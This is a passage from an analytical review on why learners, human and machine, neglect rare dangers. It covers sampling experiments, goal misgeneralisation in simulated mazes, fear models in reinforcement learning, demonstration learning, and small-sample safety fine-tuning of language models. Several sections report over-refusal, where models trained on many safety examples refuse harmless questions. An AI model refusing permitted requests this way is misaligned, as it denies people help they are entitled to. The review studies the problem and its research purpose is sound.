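These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers have measured underweighting against different standards. People who sample freely give rare events too little weight compared with the true odds, mainly because their samples contain too few of them. They also tend to give rare events less weight than people who read the odds do, sometimes even when they have complete information. But people who read the odds usually give rare events too much weight, so people who sample can give these events less weight than that and still overweight them, as in the Nottingham experiment.

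The remaining standard is the evidence each person has actually seen, and results judged by it are inconsistent. Wulff and colleagues listed 32 analyses of how people weight the frequencies they have experienced. Twelve found that people gave rare events too little weight, 17 found too much, one found roughly the right weight and two were inconclusive. The experiments differed in their problems, sampling rules and statistical models, so averaging the results would not be very informative.

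Sound inference may also explain part of the gap. Suppose a manager can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. Launching earns more on average if the chance of success is above 16.7%. A manager who knows that the chance is 20% should launch. One who has only seen one success in five launches has observed the same rate but is much less certain of the true chance. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, calculated that, if she starts with a uniform prior, there is still a 26% chance that the success rate is below 16.7%.

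They therefore added a third group, whose members saw a written record of somebody else's sample, to the usual two. Across two experiments with 513 people, about a third of the gap came from having to infer the odds from a sample instead of knowing them. The rest came from taking the sample oneself, but this part was not statistically significant. The researchers left out samples of fewer than five presses and samples in which only one outcome appeared, so these shares apply to the gap that remains after the worst sampling errors are excluded.

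It also matters whether people know what could happen. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, attributed much of the gap to the fact that people who read a description know which outcomes are possible, while people who sample may not. Someone who has never seen a button take away 32 points may not suspect that it can. Similarly, an agent that copies frequencies from a log with no failures assigns failure a probability of zero. Klingebiel and Zhu still found a gap after telling everyone the possible outcomes, so this difference in knowledge doesn't fully explain it. But Hadar and Fox's account suggests that even a little prior knowledge can protect a learner that has few examples.

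### Acting on a few remembered cases

The strongest evidence that people neglect rare events they have seen comes from experiments with repeated choices. In a second experiment by Barron and Ursino, 24 students chose 100 times between a button that lost 3 points for certain and one that had a 15% chance of losing 20. They all saw the same sequence of results for both buttons, in which the large loss came up exactly 15 times. They chose the risky button 74% of the time.

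In the second half of the experiment, the students also estimated the chance of a large loss in the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, although the loss had come up in only about 16% of the rounds so far. At 27%, taking the risk would lose 5.4 points per round on average, so by their own estimates they should have accepted the sure loss of 3, but they still took the risk.

The students' choices did them no harm overall, because both options lost an average of 3 points per round. But 10 of the 15 large losses came in the first 50 rounds, so the risky option lost an average of 4 points per round in that half, and the students still took it about 68% of the time. In the last 50 rounds, it lost an average of only 2 points per round, and they did well to take it 80% of the time.

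One explanation is that people base each choice on a few past cases, even when they have seen many. Erev reports that models with this assumption did best in a series of competitions to predict people's choices. Suppose an administrator has made 1,000 database changes, ten of which failed, and thinks of five of the 1,000 at random before deciding whether to make a backup. There is a 95% chance that none of the five failed. More data can help people who have seen too few cases, but another 1,000 changes would not help her, because she would still think of only five.

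The few cases that people use are not simply the most recent ones. When people chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one, their likelihood of making the choice favoured by a rare, extreme outcome was lowest about three rounds after that outcome and highest 11 to 16 rounds after it. Erev calls this the wavy recency effect, and explains it by supposing that people look for past moments that resemble the present one.

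For example, suppose a risky option wins 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 otherwise, so that it loses slightly on average. A person in round 64 looks back for rounds that followed the same three results as the latest three. If all three were wins, she can expect to find about 44 such rounds. If one was a loss, she can expect only about five, and there is about a 60% chance that the option made an overall profit across them. A recent loss can therefore make the risk look better by leaving her fewer similar rounds to consult.

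This way of choosing works well when events follow a pattern. If an option has repeatedly lost three times and then won, the best way to predict the next round after three losses is to look at what followed earlier runs of three losses. The odds in these experiments never changed, so ignoring most of the record only made the choice less reliable.

### Precautions, fines and taxes

Experience can also change how people respond to odds they already know. In another experiment that Erev describes, people who knew the odds from the start chose in each of 25 rounds between a sure loss of 1 shekel and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Before they saw any results, they chose the sure loss 51% of the time. From the sixth round on, they saw what both options would have given. Within a few rounds they came to prefer the risk, which they took 65% of the time.

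The change was moderate, since the participants had been almost evenly divided at first. It was not a mistake on average, because the need rate and the break-even rate were both 5%. A lack of information cannot explain the change. It more likely happened because the sure loss looked wasteful in most rounds. A run of five results contains no large loss 77% of the time.

In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) studied a more familiar precaution, computer security updates. Participants operated a simulated computer system for 20 periods of ten rounds each. They could pay for an update, in one version a fixed 10 points, to remove the risk of a failure that lost 100 points. At that price, updating was worthwhile if the chance of a failure while the update lasted was above 10%. Here too, information affected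 people's early choices more than their later ones. People who knew about automatic updates initially made fewer updates by hand, but this difference disappeared with experience.

The same reasoning applies to enforcing safety rules. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, only 20% took the risk. Erev points out that this seems to favour rare but severe fines over small, certain ones with the same average. But the preference may reverse once people have experience of breaking the rule. At these odds, someone who breaks it 100 times has a 90% chance of never paying the severe fine, but would pay the small fine every time.

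Even frequent penalties can backfire if they are too large. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave people a choice between a safe option, which had the best average return, and two risky ones. They taxed the more attractive of the risky options. A moderate tax made people safer, but too high a tax made them less safe, possibly because it drove them to the other risky option, which usually does well in a small sample, instead of to the safe one.

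### What carries over to machines

The sampling arithmetic applies to any learner, student or program, that receives its cases at random. The Basel experiment also found more neglect with smaller samples, at least when comparing 11 presses with 33, which is one sign of systematic neglect. But it varied how much data people had, not how efficiently they learned. The unmarked buttons removed most of the prior knowledge that lets people learn quickly elsewhere, so these experiments cannot show whether that knowledge would have made people more careful.

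People's reasons for taking small samples may not apply to machines. In the 2004 experiment's precaution problem, the wrong choice reduced a student's expected payment by only 0.4 cents, so sampling for longer was hardly worthwhile. A program does not get bored, but its developers pay for its data and may also stop collecting it when they expect little gain from more.

The extra weight on recent results may also not carry over to a model that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, not when the experimenter fixed the number of samples. This suggests that the effect comes at least partly from how people decide to stop, for instance right after a striking result, rather than from forgetting. A model learning from fixed demonstrations doesn't decide when to stop, though an agent that chooses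 how long to test an option does.

A program can also count every case in its log, so it doesn't have to rely on a few remembered ones. But if an agent looks up five similar jobs before each database change, it has the same weakness as the forgetful administrator, however long its log is. Some researchers have given language models the same button-pressing tasks to see whether they choose as people do.

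Frequent small penalties should work at least as well for machines as for people. If developers know that 1% of changes fail, they can deduct 5 units from the agent's reward each time it skips a backup, instead of 500 after each failure. The average penalty is the same, but the agent receives it the first time it skips a backup rather than after about 100 jobs. The developers need a larger record than the agent's own to estimate the failure rate.

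## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

In a simulator, researchers can control how rare a situation is, give an agent as much practice as they like, and let it fail without doing harm. This lets them separate having little data overall from having few examples of a particular danger, which usually occur together. In the most informative experiment, agents had plenty of data but rarely encountered one kind of situation.

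### Cheese that is usually in the corner

In this experiment, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, as in the maze experiments of Elliott and colleagues, but the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner therefore earns almost as much reward as one that goes to the cheese, although the designer wants the mouse to seek the cheese. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner can still find its way through a new maze, but it ignores cheese anywhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

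In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on mazes that mostly had the cheese in the corner, with a share α that had it elsewhere. Only the mazes with cheese elsewhere distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each agent on 256 mazes with the cheese outside the corner. The agent can always see where the cheese is, so heading for it resembles a triggered precaution. The stakes are lower, however, because an agent that misses the cheese loses only the reward for one ordinary maze.

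They also used two other games. In one, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and an agent may learn to go to the dish instead of the cheese. In the other, Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time gathering more than it can use.

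Training might leave the wrong goal in place if separating mazes are rare, because real training never finds the exact best policy. Suppose the total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes are separating. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can be perfect in ordinary mazes and loses at most 1 point in each separating one, so its average shortfall in training is at most α. Suppose also that training may end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. By Theorem 1 in the paper, if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the wrong goal in use, and its average shortfall there is more than βC. Here β is the share of mazes in use that are separating, and C is a loss that the wrong goal can exceed in each of them.

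The theorem shows that such a policy would count as near-optimal, but not that training will find it. For the database agent, ignoring the warnings in 1% of jobs loses about 5 units per job. A training process that accepts any policy within 5 units of the best might therefore produce an agent that ignores warnings, while one that accepts only policies within 1 unit would not.

### How rare is too rare

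The standard way to train such agents is domain randomisation, which generates a fresh batch of random mazes for each round of training and adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. In the corner game and in Keys and Chests, agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal until separating levels made up about 10% of the mixture. In the dish game, 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents scored well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels they still navigated competently, but to the corner, the dish or the keys.

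The agents also had plenty of data, because every round brought new mazes. If 1% of mazes were separating, for example, a run of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them, so the agents' neglect cannot come from a sample that happened to contain none. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents for substantially longer, which helped only slightly. This is good evidence that rarity alone can lead to neglect.

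It is less clear whether the agents preferred a simpler rule or the average reward gave them too little reason to change. The formula for the critical sample size predicts that enough further experience would favour the right goal, and a slight improvement fits both explanations.

The threshold also depends heavily on the game. Langosco and colleagues found in 2022 that a share of 2% prevented the problem in a version of the platform game CoinRun, though they tried no smaller share above zero. Since thresholds range from 1% to 10% across such similar games, they are a poor guide to whether an agent would learn to respond to a warning in 1% of database jobs, especially as that warning involves a much larger loss.

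### Replaying what an agent handles badly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with training for minimax regret. Here the aim is the policy π that minimises

max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is a mixture of mazes chosen by an adversary and G is the policy's expected regret on that mixture. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret only where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would fill its training with exactly those mazes.

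In theory, minimizing worst-case regret solves the problem. A policy that can see the whole maze could act perfectly in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mixture of mazes, however rare the separating mazes were at first.

In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a store of mazes. In some rounds, it draws new mazes from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates. In other rounds, it trains the agent on stored mazes and updates their estimates. Once the agent masters a maze, its regret on that maze falls and a harder one replaces it. A more advanced version also makes small random edits to the stored mazes, so one useful maze can produce many variants.

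The program needs the best possible score in a maze to estimate regret. The researchers either used the highest score the agent had achieved in that maze or calculated the true maximum from the map. In the corner game, every version of replay taught agents to go to the cheese when only 1% of mazes were separating, while domain randomisation needed 10%. The version with edits and exact maximums was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

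With estimated maximums, the editing version did worse in Keys and Chests than domain randomisation. Separating levels have only three chests, so an agent rarely scores high in them by chance. Suppose it could open all three but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, the program estimates its regret at zero, although its true regret is two chests. The program then discards the levels that matter most and fills its store with variants of other levels. An agent's own record is therefore a poor guide to its mistakes if it has never done the task well.

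The method also needs a simulator that can produce the rare situation and a reward that is correct when it does. If the ordinary mixture contains no separating mazes, replay cannot find any. The researchers could still prevent the problem in that case, but only with edits that could move the cheese away from the corner or otherwise create separating mazes.

Standing precautions pose another difficulty because the agent cannot tell which database change will fail. Skipping the backup has a regret of 499 units if the change fails, and making it has a regret of 1 if the change succeeds. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret balances the two by making a backup 99.8% of the time. It would do so even if only one change in a million failed, since minimax regret does not depend on how likely each situation is. Training for minimax regret could therefore replace neglect with much needless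 caution.

### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

The researchers made separating mazes rare, but an agent that learns from its own actions can also make a danger rare by learning to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* with a very simple game. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far to the right. To play the game, they trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts the future reward of each action and learns from a store of recent experience.

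The network soon learned to stay away from the edge. Its falls then dropped out of the stored data, and without them its predictions near the edge became less accurate as training continued. It went back to moving right everywhere, fell, and had to learn the danger again. Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger penalty does not solve this, since the penalty disappears from the data along with the falls.

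The same could happen to a database agent that trains on its latest 1,000 jobs. Once it has obeyed every warning for 1,000 jobs, about ten of the stored jobs still include a warning, but none shows what happens when the agent ignores one.

The researchers' remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They stored every dangerous situation the agent met and used dangerous situations for half of the fear model's training examples. To penalize danger, they subtracted λ times the predicted chance from the main network's estimate of future reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that this penalty need not reduce reward much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the best policy is near danger at most a share ε of the time, a perfect fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε.

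In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Balancing a pole on a cart was harder. When the fear model looked only a few steps ahead, some agents kept dropping the pole because the fear came too late for them to correct their course. Looking 20 steps ahead worked much better. Results in Atari games were mixed. Agents with a fear model scored higher in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but they died less often only in Asteroids, and about as often as before in Seaquest. In the two simple games, replaying past catastrophes more often without a fear model brought no improvement. Extra examples of an accident seem to be less useful than examples of the moments that lead up to it.

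Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested more directly whether forgetting was the cause. In their version of the video game Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe and carried a penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time but never stopped going there altogether. It may have forgotten the danger or been choosing some of its actions at random. To find out, the researchers took an agent that had mastered the game, blocked its catastrophic actions and counted how often it attempted them.

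| | Catastrophic attempts per game while training continues | Catastrophic attempts per game after training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the training helped, but removing the randomness while training continued did not. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent may therefore pass a safety test on one day of training and fail it on another, with no change in its average score.

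One of the researchers watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic move. The researchers then trained a separate network to imitate these decisions, and in Pong it blocked every later attempt. Collecting the examples was quick because the untrained agent attempted catastrophic moves often. The network needed about 120 examples of such moves, the agent attempted one in every 166 observations, and the person took 0.8 seconds over each observation. Once the agent had learned to avoid these moves, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

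Saunders and colleagues conclude that a more data-efficient agent can make this kind of supervision harder, because it learns to avoid catastrophes before it has produced many examples of them. Efficiency makes the agent safer in this case, but any system trained on its records has less evidence of danger to learn from. Developers who train a new database agent on the logs of a careful one would have the same problem.

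In the later paper *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) avoid forgetting by storing each catastrophic action in a table outside the network, together with the situation in which the agent took it. They then forbid the agent to repeat it. Several agents can share one table, so each kind of warning has to cause only one loss in total instead of one for every agent that meets it. With 100 kinds of warning and 1,000 agents, that means 100 losses instead of up to 100,000.

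In a small simulated world where some events were much rarer than others, agents with the table took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than agents trained with the usual methods. But the table matches only exact repetitions, and the agent has to be told at once which of its actions was catastrophic. Changes to a live database are rarely identical, and a ruinous mistake may happen long before the damage appears. Work on fear has also continued, for instance in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

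### When demonstrations are few

All these agents had a great deal of experience. Agents that start from a handful of demonstrations can fail in the opposite direction. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) found this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* when they varied the number of demonstrations. Their agents used camera images to steer a point around a block or through a narrow passage. Some demonstrations reached the goal, and others deliberately hit an obstacle to show where the danger was. From these, the agent learned a safe set, the region it predicts it can cross safely, and then practised on its own inside it.

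The agent needed at least 125 demonstrations to earn any reward when it had to steer around the block, and at least 50 in the narrow passage. In a third task, where it controlled its acceleration instead of its speed, it earned no reward with any number of demonstrations tested.

The agents lost their basic competence because they became too cautious, not because they neglected danger. An agent with few demonstrations often missed the goal in its first attempts. Each failure shrank the safe set, until the agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it started. It could then no longer gather the experience that would have corrected this prediction.

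Quessy and colleagues then had the agent discard its latest 25 attempts whenever they had gone badly. This method, which they call optimistic forgetting, reduced the minimum number of demonstrations needed to steer around the block from 125 to 25. It also made the third task possible with 125 demonstrations. The learning curves track reward, not collisions, so they don't show whether agents trained this way were less safe. They may have been, because the attempts the method deletes include those that ended in collisions.

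Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, measured safety separately from success. A person steered simulated robots by keyboard without breaking any safety rules. The robots then learned from these demonstrations and from their own practice. They received the reward for the task but not the safety cost, which adds up rule violations. The researchers' method, SafeQIL, lowers the value it assigns to situations that look unlike those in the demonstrations. The table gives SafeQIL's averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

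| Demonstrations | Navigation: reward | Navigation: safety cost | Pushing an object: reward | Pushing an object: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 34 ± 3 | −0.6 ± 0.7 | 57 ± 30 |
| 80 | 3.2 ± 1.0 | 30 ± 10 | −3.4 ± 3.0 | 58 ± 18 |
| 160 | 11.3 ± 2.0 | 34 ± 11 | −2.6 ± 3.3 | 100 ± 10 |
| 320 | 6.6 ± 6.8 | 44 ± 8 | −1.7 ± 1.0 | 77 ± 44 |
| None (trained on reward alone) | 27.5 ± 0.2 | 49 ± 2 | 1.5 ± 0.0 | 245 ± 29 |

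Increasing the number of demonstrations from 40 to 320 did not make the robots safer, and may have made them less safe in the pushing task. If scarce data were the main reason for unsafe behaviour, the extra demonstrations should have reduced it. The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted, since the larger sets came from several sessions on different days. A robot would then have seen different responses to nearly identical situations and learned none of them well.

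The differences are uncertain because each condition had only three runs, and the researchers also adjusted SafeQIL's settings for each demonstration set size. The hazards were common, so the experiment tests safety in general more than precautions that are rarely needed. It does show why safety and success need separate measurements. With 160 navigation demonstrations, another method had a safety cost of 6.6, less than a fifth of SafeQIL's, but it apparently stayed safe by failing at the task, since its reward was −7.1.

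### Demonstrations that stay away from danger

Even a very large number of demonstrations can leave out the danger. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) gave an example in which an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one and should avoid certain unsafe cells. One move in five goes in a random direction. They tested apprenticeship learning, which first infers from demonstrations what the expert is trying to achieve and then finds a policy that achieves it.

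The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. After 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's policy had an 82.6% chance. The learner had learned that the goal was valuable, but it treated unsafe cells like any others.

The way the demonstrations were chosen explains much of this. All 10,000 reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. An expert who enters one in 24.6% of attempts would almost never avoid them 10,000 times in a row, so the failures must have been left out. Collecting 10,000 safe attempts would have taken about 13,300 in total, and the other 3,300 would have shown what to avoid. A larger set chosen the same way would not have helped, as with the filter that keeps only completed jobs.

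Zhou and Li supplied the missing evidence with a program that checks each new policy against a safety limit. If the policy breaks the limit, the program lists the policy's most likely failures, and the learner then looks for a policy that resembles the expert's and differs from these counterexamples. With a limit of 20%, the chance of entering an unsafe cell fell to 19.0%, and with a limit of 5% it fell to 4.2%, far below the expert's. The program needs a complete model of the grid and a list of the unsafe cells, which is much more information than most developers have.

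Another approach is to expose the demonstrators to danger. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, observed that a skilled driver rarely comes close to an obstacle and so rarely shows how to get away from one. Their method adds a push to the robot's movement while the expert steers. At each moment, it calculates the push that would bring the robot closest to a collision, assuming the expert then responds as well as possible. The strength of the push varies at random up to a maximum. The record contains only the expert's actions, so the robot learns the corrections and not the pushes.

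They compared this with ordinary behaviour cloning on a simulated wheeled robot among obstacles and a simulated aircraft taxiing on a runway. Cloned policies had more accidents, and the difference was largest when there were few demonstrations. Adding demonstrations improved cloning only slowly, because the expert still never visited some dangerous positions. Random pushes did not make the wheeled robot safer, so the benefit came from directing the pushes towards danger.

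Greater safety came with worse performance. When the researchers raised the maximum push for the wheeled robot from 20% to 60% of its steering range, collisions fell from 19% to 7% of runs, but the collision-free runs reached the goal less efficiently, scoring 6% worse on average. For the aircraft, stronger pushes reduced the share of runs that left the runway from 66% to 11%, but it strayed further from the centre line.

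The researchers then tested both methods on a real quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. A person demonstrated the flights, and each policy flew five times through each of four arrangements of obstacles. The cloned policy collided in 11 of its 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL policy never collided. Twenty flights are too few to rule out rare accidents, since a drone that crashes on 14% of its flights has about a 5% chance of completing 20 flights without crashing.

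This is some of the clearest evidence that a small set of demonstrations can teach a precaution if someone chooses the situations well. The method can add recoveries that were missing from the data, which the later reweighting of critical moments by Ciftci, Kang and colleagues cannot do. But someone has to define failure in advance, and few companies would let a program push their administrators towards deleting a live database.

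### Learning the stakes from a demonstrator's care

A demonstrator can also reveal a danger without going near it. Young animals learn to fear a predator from their parents' reaction, without seeing an attack. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, proposed that machines could learn from people's caution in a similar way. They built a small grid with a cliff along one side, where a player chooses a direction and a level of care for each move. At care level c, the move goes as planned with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each extra level halves the chance of a random move but increases the penalty for making the move.

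A simplified calculation shows how much a single careful step can reveal about the loss from falling. Suppose that each level of care lowers the player's score by 1 point and that a slip beside the cliff leads over the edge a quarter of the time. If L is the loss from falling, raising care from c − 1 to c prevents an average loss of L × 2^(−c)/4. A sensible player therefore adds levels until the next one would save less than 1 point. Stopping at level 3 implies that L is between 32 and 64 points, while stopping at level 9 implies that it is between 2,048 and 4,096.

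A demonstration of a backup provides much less information. It shows only that the administrator thinks the backup is worthwhile, which at a failure rate of 1% means she expects to lose more than 100 units if a change fails. She would do the same if the loss were 500 units or a million.

In the experiment, a method without care signals learned from 10,000 simulated runs that the cliff was bad, but greatly underestimated how bad. A person then played ten runs, holding down a key for longer to take more care. The researchers' method recovered the severity of the fall from these ten runs, although its other estimates varied considerably. The two methods also differed in how they inferred rewards, so care signals may not account for the whole improvement. The player was one of the researchers and knew exactly how bad a fall would be.

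Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that outside a game, the speed of a person's actions could indicate care. In an administrator's log, the signs might be pauses, repeated checks or a trial run on a copy. Developers who shorten demonstrations by removing steps that seem unnecessary would delete this evidence.

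## Experiments with language models trained on few examples

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In fine-tuning, it is trained on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want, such as good answers or records of finished jobs. The pretraining text already covers backups and lost databases, so an agent built this way needs to add less information to its rule to include the precaution. Developers have used this prior knowledge to justify very small fine-tuning sets.

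### The claim that less is more

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of well-chosen examples should be enough for fine-tuning. They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from an existing collection of tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

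People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In further experiments with a smaller model, training on more varied questions and better answers improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind helped little.

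LIMA could hold a conversation with several turns even though none of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples was one. It became much better at such conversations when the researchers added 30 handwritten ones, about 3% of the enlarged set. A pretrained model can therefore pick up an uncommon behaviour from a few dozen examples.

The subject of the examples still matters. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment in which a newer, smaller model was trained either on LIMA's examples or on 1,000 examples of one skill, such as school mathematics. The specialised sets produced much better results on their own skills. A general set of 1,000 examples may likewise fail to bring out a precaution, even if the model's earlier training covered it.

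### LIMA's 13 safety examples

Thirteen of LIMA's examples, or 1.3%, contained a toxic or malicious request. The researchers wrote answers that refused some or all of each request and explained why. Refusing is a triggered precaution, because the request itself contains the sign of danger.

LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for example, but was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied. With only ten malicious prompts, the true rate of safe answers to such prompts could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Zhou and colleagues gave no results for a model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed.

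The comparison with other models was a poor way to find such failures. If one dangerous kind of request made up 1% of the 300 prompts, a model that mishandled it every time would lose only about three comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also chose which version of the model to keep by judging its answers to 50 held-out prompts. A random set of 50 has a 61% chance of lacking a case that arises 1% of the time, so developers who use little test data as well as little training data can easily miss a rare case in both.

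### LIMI's 78 demonstrations

Xiao and colleagues applied the same idea to agents. Their model LIMI, trained on 78 tasks, scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten long programming and research tasks. The model they started from scored 47.8% when trained instead on 10,000 examples from another dataset. Sixty of the 78 tasks came from the work of developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from changes to public software projects. Doctoral students then worked through each task with GPT-5.

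LIMI's training set has only 78 demonstrations, but they average 42,400 tokens (words or parts of words), for a total of about 3.3 million. LIMA's 1,000 examples total only 750,000. A precaution that the agent takes several times per job could appear hundreds of times in LIMI's data, but a warning that arises in one job out of 100 could still be missing from all 78 demonstrations.

Xiao and colleagues report that the demonstrations include recovery from errors, which should help an agent that makes mistakes. But they kept collecting attempts at each task until one succeeded. Keeping only completed tasks would exclude an attempt that rightly stopped at a warning, unless the collectors counted stopping as success.

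One test task asks for a data store that can recover after a crash, and another asks for a chat program that loses no messages if it closes unexpectedly. But the user requests these safeguards, and an agent that can build them may still not back up the user's own files without being told to. A third task ends with an instruction to clean up unnecessary scripts and test outputs, and a careful agent would check the files before deleting them.

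AgencyBench's scoring does not reward an agent for asking which files to keep. It measures how many requirements the agent meets in its first response, how many tasks it completes within three rounds and how many rounds it has left over. An agent that used a round to ask would probably score lower. LIMI's 73.5% therefore measures how much work it finished, not how cautious it was.

The improvement was also much smaller on tests less like the training tasks. Without the command-line tools it had trained with, LIMI averaged 50.0% on a group of other tests, compared with 48.7% for the starting model. On one of them, a simulation of customer service for a shop, LIMI scored 49.1%, below the starting model's 52.6%.

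### How safety changes with the number of examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added varying numbers of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000, to 20,000 general training examples. Each safety example paired a malicious request with a safe answer, usually a refusal. Without the safety examples, a model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Its answers became less harmful with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. Standard tests showed no loss of general ability.

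With 2,000 safety examples, the model became too careful. It refused more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, similar to "How can I kill weeds?" Researchers call this over-refusal, and it corresponds to an agent that stops at false warnings.

Even without safety examples, the model gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often wrote in support of such a claim when told to. This suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main problem, and it fits the idea that pretraining supplies the judgement and fine-tuning connects it to behaviour. The connection could be narrow, however. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" were less reliable at refusing the same request phrased as an instruction to write a guide.

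Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, measured the effect in smaller steps. They took a model that could follow instructions but had no safety training and fine-tuned it on different numbers of safety examples.

| Safety examples | Unsafe answers to 2,000 harmful prompts | Refusals of 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
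| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Increasing the number of examples from 600 to 1,200 reduced the unsafe answers from 55 to 17, but another 600 examples reduced them only to 14. Over-refusal stayed near 12% throughout these increases. When the researchers added 1,200 examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, over-refusal fell to 1.4% and the share of unsafe answers was 1.10%.

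These figures are too favourable because the harmful test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples. On another test, the model trained on the final set of 2,400 examples gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of plainly harmful requests and 12.5% of requests that disguised their purpose. It also refused 35% of the harmless questions in one test and 52% in another. The levelling off in the table therefore means that the model had learned most of what this dataset could teach it, not that 1,200 examples covered every kind of danger.

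More data can keep helping with less obvious dangers. Li, Yu and colleagues also trained the model on a random 2,400 examples from a different dataset and on all 262,000 examples in it. In one test, the larger set reduced the rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests from 33.1% to 14.9%, but the rate for plain requests barely changed, from 5.9% to 5.7%. With a second model, however, the rate for disguised requests rose slightly, from 10.7% to 12.3%.

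### Twenty safe answers per category

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer safe examples in *Dialectics of Alignment*. They first trained several "experts", small additions to a language model, each on unsafe answers about one category of harm, such as cybercrime. Then they froze the experts and trained a router on safe and informative answers. At each layer of the model, the router chooses two experts for every token and mixes their outputs.

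The main version used 200 safe answers in each of four categories, but the researchers found that 20 per category were enough to match the safety of RealSafe-R1, an existing model with safety training. This is a modest standard, since RealSafe-R1 gave safe answers to only about 75% of the prompts in their main test.

The method also used more than 10,000 unsafe answers per category. The router cannot add content, so the combined model's information about drugs or hacking has to come from the original model and the experts. When the researchers trained the experts on a stock refusal instead of unsafe answers, the combined model refused almost everything, which made it safe but of little use.

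| Training method | Safe answers used | Safe responses in the four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 800 | 12% to 20% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8,000 | 71% to 79% |
| Router with experts trained on safe answers | 800 | 73% on average |
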